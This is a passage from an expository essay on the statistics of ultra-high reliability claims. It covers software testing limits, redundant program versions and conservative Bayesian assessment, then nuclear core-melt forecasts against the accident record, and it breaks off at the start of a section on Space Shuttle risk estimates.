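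But testers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it. By then A1 would fail about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and at a tenth of a second per input, finding the bug would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The estimate for A1 may well be too low, since none of its last three fixes cut the failure probability by as much as half.

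Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Their explanation is that bugs which cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining bugs take longer to find and matter less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one, so after each fix testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the program as much as before.

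If testers could run through inputs quickly, testing would take much less time for a system that rarely receives one. The expected testing time before a failure is the time per input times the number of inputs in a mission, divided by the allowed probability of failure. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second and the limit is still one in a billion per ten hours. A system that receives one input per minute would need about 1,900 years of testing. At one input per day it would need 16 months, and at one per month, 16 days.

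This does not help with flight controls, because testers cannot change how often the controls receive inputs. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually do more computing per input, and that checking each answer takes time. Reactor shutdown software comes closer to meeting the condition because demands on it are rare.

### Development methods, small steps and proofs

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence, such as a development process with a good record, could make up for the missing test data. Their formula for the expected chance of success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it would take 998 successful products in a row to raise that chance to 99.9%. It is hard to see how a company could establish such a record, because a product counts as a success only if it reached the required reliability, which nobody can check. In their 2011 follow-up,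 *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended development practices work.

In other fields, engineers often build trust by changing a proven design a little at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. This assumes that improving one part won't make the whole system worse. That assumption can fail even in a mechanical structure, where strengthening one part may shift the load onto another that is too weak to carry it. In some large software programs, reliability eventually stops improving because each fix is as likely to do harm as good.

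Programmers can prove mathematically that a program matches its formal specification for every possible input, but this does not remove the need for statistics. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case nobody knows whether the program's failure rate is tiny or large. The specification may also misstate what the software needs to do in the real world. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any problem.

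The tools have improved since then. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a trial at Warwick University in which three engineers separately checked designs for car software that contained 48 planted errors. Each used a different method, and all three found every planted error. The engineer using a proof-based tool, which Tudor's own company makes, was 60 to 80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted.

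Better tools help less with wrong requirements, which Daniels and Tudor consider the main weakness in aviation software. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. The software did what its requirements specified, as did MCAS on the 737 MAX, so a proof that either system met its requirements would have succeeded.

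### Separately written programs

Engineers use redundancy to protect against hardware failures, and they can try the same with software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run together, and the system acts on the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion (3p², where p is the failure rate of each version). At one execution per second, the chance of the system failing in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

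Testers cannot confirm that versions fail independently when failures are this rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure.

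It is easier to test whether programs fail independently when they are less reliable. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of a missile-interception program, which programmers at two universities had written independently. On average, a version failed on 7 of every 10,000 inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. Zhao (2016) reviews the experiment and its successors in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*.

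Critics objected that the programmers were students rather than professionals. Professionals might well have produced fewer joint failures, but other researchers' experiments also contradicted independence. In another project, teams in England, Finland and Norway wrote a nuclear protection program under very good quality control. All the faults they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification, and separate teams are likely to share faults of that kind. More seriously, Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments only work on programs that fail fairly often, so applying the results, good or bad, to ultra-reliable software means extrapolating.

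Programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate and the specification is perfect. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in 1985. Suppose every team handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and one team in ten fails on each of the other 1%. An average version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. When the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail as well. In general, the chance of a joint failure exceeds the figure for independent failures by the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

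Littlewood and Miller later generalised the model to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another, and joint failures could then be even rarer than if the programs failed independently. But engineers have no grounds for assuming this in advance.

Extra versions still help. Les Hatton calculated from the Knight and Leveson data that a system of three versions was on average 45 times as reliable as a single one. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500. He estimated that the best methods for writing a single version gave only a tenfold improvement, and concluded that several versions were preferable where failure is costly. But in a 1990 reply to their critics, which Daniels and Tudor quote, Knight and Leveson wrote that relying on this technique for ultra-high reliability where lives are at stake raised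 "important ethical and moral questions". In 2022 European and American aviation regulators were still trying to resolve their differences over the technique.

### No number for aircraft, a modest one for Sizewell B

The aviation standard DO-178B (1992) and its successor DO-178C (2011) set objectives for how manufacturers develop and check software. Neither states a failure probability for the finished product, on the grounds that available methods of estimating one are not trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that regulators require a very low failure probability but, since nobody can prove that the software achieves it, certify the software by another, insufficient method. Some people called this interpretation a caricature.

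Daniels and Tudor reply that the approach has worked. They write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to these standards failed to meet its requirements. They put the world fleet at about 27,000 commercial jets. At nine hours a day each, these jets would fly nearly 90 million hours a year. If all of them used such software, ten years without such a loss would put the rate below about one in 300 million hours, by the rule of three. That is well below the one in ten million hours that British regulators originally allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. This record is substantial evidence, but it did not exist when the first of these aircraft entered service, and it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong.

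British nuclear guidance allowed numerical reliability claims for safety-critical software, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, no claim could put the probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate equipment.

The Sizewell B reactor in England had a software-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary system built in hardware. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how the reactor was licensed in the early 1990s. The original requirement for the primary system was a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could justify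 a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the new figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the program. Testers ran a large statistical test only after the reactor had its licence, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

The number of tests needed for such a claim follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 99% confidence instead of 95%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01 gives n ≈ 4.6/p. Testers therefore need about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000. They must also choose test demands with the same probabilities as in real operation, and detect every failure.

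Sizewell B shows that engineers can sometimes relax a software requirement enough for testing to confirm it. The plant still needed a much lower probability that both systems would fail on the same demand, which Littlewood and Strigini give as 1 in 10 million. If the primary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the secondary must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the demands where the primary fails. Tests of the primary system alone cannot establish that. For a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, the combined requirement was 1 in a billion, which would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands to support directly.

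Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the available evidence. They deny that the 1993 paper set this limit at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, although many readers believed it did. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but with enough tests the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is reliable and detects every wrong answer.

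### Starting from an expert's doubt

During the Sizewell B discussions, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, does not require a complete prior, which experts find very hard to provide. The expert states only a doubt x that the failure probability is below a value y. Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the worst result.

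The worst prior puts all the expert's confidence, 1 − x, on a failure probability of exactly y, and all the doubt on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.0009 and y = 0.0001, this comes to 0.00099991, or just under 1 in 1,000. An expert who wants to claim 1 in 1,000 in this way must be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000. With 99% confidence, the result could never be better than 1 in 100, however small y was. As in the worst-case treatment of a flawed analysis, the expert's doubt, x, soon contributes more to the result than y does.

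Tests reduce this pessimism quickly, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst case then becomes a system that fails often, but not so often that it would probably have failed already. In the example, ten failure-free tests lower the worst-case chance of failure from 0.001 to about 0.00013, and a hundred lower it to 0.000103. So few tests have such a large effect only because the expert was already 99.91% confident that the chance of failure was 1 in 10,000 or lower. More testing cannot bring the figure below 0.0001, because the expert has given no reason to believe the chance of failure is lower than that.

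The figure can go lower if the expert also thinks the software might contain no faults. For a very simple program that engineers have checked formally, the absence of faults may be easier to believe than a tiny but non-zero failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby used this idea for systems with a complex main channel and a very simple backup. Suppose the main channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The system then fails on at most 1 demand in a million. They can multiply these probabilities, unlike the failure rates of two programs, because a hard demand does not affect whether the backup is perfect.

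The assessor may still have made a mistake that affects both channels, such as misunderstanding the requirements. To account for this, a worked example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds a common-cause probability of 1 in 100,000, the lowest that the British nuclear industry may claim. The total becomes 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the common-cause term.

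*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the conservative method to tests in which some failures occur. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor instead gives only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three ranges of values, and the same claim requires 46,861 demands.

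If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the flat prior and 52,320 for the conservative method. These figures are based on the assumption that fixing the bug did not make the software more reliable. This is more cautious than disregarding the failure and starting again. For some choices of the ranges, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

### Whether past use counts as a test

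Manufacturers often want to reuse software in a safety-critical system because it has run for years without trouble. The standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems in many industries, gives guidance on such "proven in use" claims, including a table of how many failure-free hours or demands such a claim requires.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client whose operating system has run for 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. By the usual arithmetic, 46 million failure-free hours would be enough to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per hour. They argue that the client still could not make this claim, because it requires future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. For an operating system, everything that arrives between start-up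 and shutdown counts as a single input, and the same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice.

Small differences in inputs or conditions can change how a program behaves. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and records of normal use will not show what happens if that combination occurs during operation. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

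Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach for most software. In one of their examples, a program's counter overflows after 65,535 correct runs, so the next run is certain to fail. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

The two sides partly agree. Ladkin and Littlewood would exclude the program with the counter because its behaviour depends on earlier runs, but they accept the statistics for software that returns to the same starting state after each demand, as many reactor protection systems do. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumptions may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. The two sides disagree mainly about how much real software meets such conditions.

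*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who is unsure whether test results are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. A long run without failures may mean that the software rarely fails, but it may also mean that failures come in clusters and the tests have not yet reached one. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, continued failure-free testing eventually reduces it further. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few.

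Some engineers would rather not use failure probabilities for software at all. Littlewood and Strigini respond that anyone who prefers one set of development practices to another is already making a claim about the probability of accidents. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a more practical reason for having a number. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails on its own. The backup has a failure probability of 1 in 100, and the third part 1 in 100,000. Analysts often give software an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third part appear to cause almost all the risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup fail together with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from the third part, so engineers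 who trusted the first calculation would improve the wrong component.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake, and for some programs testers can get one quickly. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could run 4.61 million tests in about four hours. If none fail, they support a claim of 1 failure in a million demands with 99% confidence. The tests must represent real use, and the testers need an automatic way to recognise wrong answers. If a program has few enough possible inputs, testers can try them all. For software that runs continuously in real time, a claim of 1 failure in a million hours would take 4.61 million hours of testing, or about 526 years on a single unit.

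## Reactor core melts: forecasts since 1975 and the accident record

The reliability of a reactor's protection system is one input to a larger calculation, which estimates how often the fuel will melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms continue to decay. If every means of cooling fails, the fuel eventually melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity.

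In 1957, before any large commercial reactor had run in the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely a disastrous release was. Their answers were around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) reports that the commission's officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove it until the late 1960s.

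### How the Reactor Safety Study reached 1 in 20,000

In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk. About 60 people worked on the project for three years. Their report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. This estimate relied on calculation because the operating record was too short to support it. US commercial reactors of the same types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which by the rule of three supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

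Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, one for each of the main American designs. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water that cools the core stays liquid and heats a second circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, it turns to steam in the reactor vessel. For each plant, the team drew event trees that began with a burst pipe or an unplanned shutdown and branched according to which safety systems worked. The trees contained roughly a thousand sequences that ended in a core melt, but a few of these accounted for most of the estimated frequency of melts. For most of the safety systems, the team used fault trees to estimate how often they would fail.

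One important sequence in the pressurised-water reactor begins when the plant loses its outside electricity supply:

| Step | Probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.2 per year | Operating experience |
| The auxiliary feedwater pumps, which then have to carry away the heat, also fail | 0.00015 | Fault tree |
| Nobody restores outside power within about an hour | 0.2 | Operating experience |
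| All three happen | 0.000006 per year | Multiplication |

The second number already accounts for the pumps being more likely to fail without outside power. With outside power, they would fail on only 4 demands in 100,000. Without it, the electric pumps need the plant's diesel generators, and this plant shared one generator with the reactor next door.

Small leaks contributed most to the total for this reactor. The team estimated that a hole between half an inch and two inches wide would open in a pipe or fitting about once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling would then fail at the start about 9 times in 1,000, and about 6 times in 1,000 later, when it had to begin reusing the leaked water. Together these give about 15 core melts per million reactor-years; the team's full calculation gave 20. In the boiling-water reactor, the main danger was a failure to remove the remaining heat after one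 of the roughly ten ordinary shutdowns each year.

The fault trees required failure rates for pumps, valves, switches and people. Reactors had not run long enough to supply them, so the team drew on 77 sources, including chemical works, coal-fired power stations and the armed forces. The rates varied so much between sources that the team gave each rate a range, usually with a top value 10 or 100 times the bottom one. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the result, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results indicated how uncertain the answer was. The team concluded that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

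Analysts relied on judgement at every stage. They decided which industrial records applied to reactors and where to stop extending a fault tree. Specialists raised the estimated failure rates of parts that would have to work in hot steam and radiation. The team put the chance that the reactor vessel would burst at 1 in 10 million per year, too low to affect the total. It also judged that large electrical fires would add little. Then, in March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team worked out how close that fire had come to melting the core and put the chance of a melt from such fires at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or a fifth of the risk from everything else. It decided that its earlier judgement still held.

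### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study as soon as a draft appeared, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method of event trees and fault trees, but they could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were sure the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five but couldn't say by how much.

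They found errors in both directions. The study gave operators little credit for improvising, which made the risk look higher, and it handled common-cause failures poorly, which probably made it look lower. The group's harshest words were for a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion. If 1% of single failures disable all the rods, the answer is one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as the lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

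√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurd, because nobody believed that the rods were fully independent, yet including it made the answer a thousand times lower than the upper limit. An ordinary average of the two limits would have been about 500 times higher than that answer.

NRC staff had meanwhile used an actual failure to estimate the risk that a reactor would not shut down when needed. The shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany had failed during a test, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. At that rate, if monthly tests leave such a fault undetected for two weeks on average, the system is out of action for about 6 hours in every 100,000. That was four or five times the study's figure for the whole system, so the bad formula had distorted the result less than it might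 have.

The review group also objected that the study had applied its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences between them. In the boiling-water reactor studied, an automatic pump trip cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten, but many of the other reactors lacked this feature. The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were as unimportant as the study had concluded. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate well below the limit set by experience.

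Others thought the study overstated the risk. NRC records show that the commission's regulatory staff had called the accident probabilities in the 1974 draft "generally too conservative". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the electricity industry, agreed with Lewis that the error range was far too narrow, but concluded that the average risk was most likely 12 times too high, which would put the true rate around 1 in 200,000.

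### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

US commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was 2%, and at the top of the study's range it was about 10%. At the industry's more optimistic figure of 1 in 200,000, it was 0.2%. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the industry's figure but only mildly surprising given Rasmussen's. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* also judged the accident consistent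 with the study's probability for a release of that kind. Uppuluri quotes a remark by Lewis that people tend to think anything that happens cannot have been improbable.

The accident more clearly supported the study's findings about what kind of failure to expect. The President's Commission that investigated it classed the stuck valve as a small-break loss of coolant, which the study had found to be the largest contributor to core melts in its pressurised-water reactor. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its rules gave enough attention to small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error, although the study had found all three important.

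The study did worse on the details. It allowed for operators failing to do something necessary, but had no good way to model a crew stopping a safety system that was working. It also assumed that the containment building would eventually fail after a core melt, if only because molten fuel would eat through the floor. At Three Mile Island, the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and the containment held. In *Supplemental view*, a statement attached to the commission's report, Pigford argued that earlier studies had suggested far more core damage and larger releases than occurred. Inspections in the 1980s revealed much more melting than investigators had realised in 1979, which weakened his point about core damage but made the small release more impressive.

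### Counting near misses

Because core melts are rare, Lewis and colleagues recommended studying less serious events with the same event trees. This led to precursor analysis, in which an analyst takes a real event and calculates the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core.

On 8 May 1974, for example, staff at Turkey Point 3 in Florida tested the plant's three auxiliary feedwater pumps and none of them started. Nothing was wrong with the reactor at the time, so no harm came of it. But suppose the pumps had been out of order for two weeks. With the Reactor Safety Study's figures for outside power, the chance that the plant would have lost power during those two weeks and not regained it within an hour was

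0.2 × 2/52 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0015

or about 1 in 650. With pumps in normal condition, the same fortnight would have carried a risk of about 1 in 4 million. (This is a simplified calculation. Other faults could also have created a need for the pumps, and the crew might have managed to start one by hand.)

The analyst does this for every precursor, counting an actual core melt as a probability of 1, then adds up the probabilities and divides by the reactor-years. If 100 reactors had ten events like this one in a year, the expected number of core melts would be 0.015, or about one per 6,500 reactor-years.

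Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to the American record from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports that plant owners had sent to the regulator, examined 529 closely, and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage, which includes serious fuel damage short of a full meltdown, at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. This was 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts.

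About half of the total came from Three Mile Island. The next largest contributors were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which a dropped light bulb cut off power to many of the control room's instruments. William Cottrell, director of the centre that produced the report, warned in its preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island was due every 4 years or every 100.

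The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo (Minogue, 1983), describes how INPO reached this number. INPO objected on engineering grounds that the event trees were too generic and that crews deserved more credit for finding ways round a failure. But it also counted reactor-years up to 1982 while leaving out every precursor after 1979. And it took credit for repairs that plants had made because of the accidents, although those repairs can't lower the rate at which accidents had already happened.

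After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290. Published PRAs of individual plants averaged about 1 in 3,300. Minogue found the two sets of results compatible once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, on the assumption that plants had fixed the causes of all three. Leaving them out is a large concession, because they are the three worst events in the record and the most important to forecast correctly.

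Minarick and Kukielka did find that many of their rates for starting events and for failures of safety functions were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. Minogue explains that these rates are more trustworthy than the figure for core damage. Analysts can observe how often a plant loses power, but each further step along the event tree depends more on extrapolation, so the figure for core damage is the least reliable. Precursor analysis therefore tests the early steps of a PRA better than it tests the estimate of core damage, which both methods calculate in much the same way.

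Later estimates were lower. A preliminary figure for 1980 and 1981 was about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, and the volume of *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* for those years also reported a reduction, though not every part of it was statistically significant. Such figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. At Browns Ferry in 1980, for example, many control rods failed to go in fully when the crew shut the reactor down. The analysts gave this only a 3 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, largely because the system had worked properly not long before and so could not have been faulty for long.

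The programme continued, and Forester later filled a gap in the series with *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which identified 109 precursors from 1982 and 1983 at 51 reactors. Serious precursors have since become rare. The best-known came in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complained that PRAs treat ageing as harmless and reactor vessels as unable to fail.

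### The forecast against the record

By 2026, commercial reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in the United States and a little over 20,000 worldwide. These figures are rounded, but an error of a few hundred reactor-years would hardly change the results.

At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core melts in the American record is 0.25. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k accidents when m are expected is

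e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

The chance of no melt is then e^(−0.25), or 78%, and the chance of one or more is 22%. There has been one, at Three Mile Island, so the American record fits the forecast well.

The expected number of accidents worldwide is 1. The formula gives a 37% chance of no accident, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two, and 8% of three or more. The usual count is three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (Soviet Union, 1986), and Fukushima Daiichi (Japan, 2011). Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the count of melted cores is five, and the chance of five or more is only 0.4%.

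| Record | Events | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0.25 | 22% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |
| World, by accident | 3 | 1 | 8% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| World, by melted core | 5 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| World without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 | 26% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |

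The 0.4% figure overstates the evidence against the forecast. The same tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors, so their melts were not independent and the Poisson formula doesn't apply to them. Counting Fukushima as one event, for a total of three, is better for testing a forecast with this formula, though five is the right number for someone who wants to know how many reactors will be lost. But a method that assesses one reactor at a time cannot predict three melts from one tsunami, which is a real gap that the table can't measure.

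The record of 20,000 reactor-years can rule out some forecasts. If someone had predicted a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for all the world's reactors over the whole period, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.2, and the chance of three or more about 1 in 900. The 1983 average of published PRAs, 1 in 3,300, implies about six accidents, with a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record is therefore consistent with both that average and the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which is six times lower.

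### Which accidents should count

Some statisticians have ignored PRAs and estimated the rate from accidents alone. In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting (2016) estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's 440 or so reactors would average slightly more than one every decade, compared with about one every 45 years at the Reactor Safety Study's rate. They also looked for signs that the industry had learned from experience and found little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used.

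Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied a much broader class, nuclear events that cost at least 20 million dollars. They found that the rate of these events fell considerably after Chernobyl, to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. But the worst events remained so costly that the three estimated an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years, and of another Fukushima every 60 to 150. "Accidents per reactor-year" can mean very different things in different studies. Most of the events in this one were not core melts, so its overall rate cannot be compared directly with a PRA's core-melt estimate.

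One reply is that plants have improved, so old accidents are a poor guide to present risk. Rasmussen's team made this argument in advance, warning readers not to multiply 1 in 20,000 by the number of reactors expected in 2000 because later plants would be safer. The falling precursor estimates partly support them. But even if we assume that American plants completely removed the causes of Three Mile Island, and count only the years since, we have about 4,600 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 1 in 1,500, so the record alone is still far too short to confirm 1 in 20,000. As with the fixes to the 737 MAX, excluding each accident once engineers have corrected its cause also makes the original forecast look better than it was.

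Another reply is that Chernobyl should be left out. Its reactor was a Soviet design that could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and it had no full containment building. No American PRA covered such a reactor, so leaving it out is reasonable, and the forecast then looks quite good, with a 26% chance of at least two accidents. But reactors should be included or excluded based on their design, regardless of how that affects the result. A count limited to reactors like those in the study must also exclude the accident-free years of all other reactors, while a count of all reactors must include the smaller fuel melts in older designs, such as the two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

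Fukushima is much harder to exclude. The reactors that melted were American-designed boiling-water reactors, closely related to the one Rasmussen's team had studied. Losing outside power and then the diesel generators was a familiar path to a core melt in PRAs, but the Japanese operator and regulators had misjudged how high the sea could rise. Defenders of PRA point out that many assessments covered only faults inside the plant and left out floods and earthquakes, so a tsunami doesn't show that their numbers were wrong. That is a fair defense of the analysts, but it also means that anyone who took those numbers for the total risk was mistaken. The Reactor Safety Study did consider floods and earthquakes, and it concluded that they added little to the risk, partly because regulations required plants to withstand them.

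### Designs that have never run

Developers now calculate far lower rates for new reactors. The American company NuScale calculated a core-damage rate of about 3 in 10 billion per year for each module of its original small reactor, counting only internal faults at full power. The NRC approved a larger version in May 2025. The makers of the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor that Ontario began building in 2025, put its rate below 1 in 10 million per year. Neither design has operated yet.

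There are good engineering reasons to expect these reactors to be safer. Gravity and natural circulation cool the core, so the reactors need no pumps, diesel generators or quick action by a crew in many of the situations that dominated the Reactor Safety Study. Taking those failures out of the event tree removes most of the calculated risk. A growing share of the remaining risk comes from things that analysts find hard to include in the tree, such as a fault in the analysis or an earthquake worse than the designers allowed for.

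Ord and colleagues' point about flawed analyses applies strongly to NuScale's estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that its engineers missed a problem that raises the true rate to 1 in 10,000 per module per year would add more than 300 times the calculated figure to the expected rate. A hundred modules running for ten years without core damage would only put the rate below about 1 in 330.

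## The Space Shuttle: estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100

The Space Shuttle failed often enough for its flight record to test some of the predictions about its safety. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the 25th mission, in January 1986, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003 because foam insulation from the external fuel tank had punctured the front edge of its wing during launch.

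### Why NASA stopped calculating

Early in the Apollo programme, NASA's Moon mission planners calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely, according to *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019). NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and the agency cancelled the work.

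The Apollo figures were far too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that analysts had combined cautious values for the subsystems instead of best estimates. Nine crews flew to the Moon and all returned, which would have been almost impossible if each crew had only a 1 in 11 chance of surviving.

But their return did not show that the risk was small. NASA's inspector general now puts it at 1 in 10 per mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. At that rate, the chance of nine safe returns in a row was 39%. The head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded that "statistics don't count for anything", but Jones adds that the alarming forecast had itself pushed engineers to make the missions safer.

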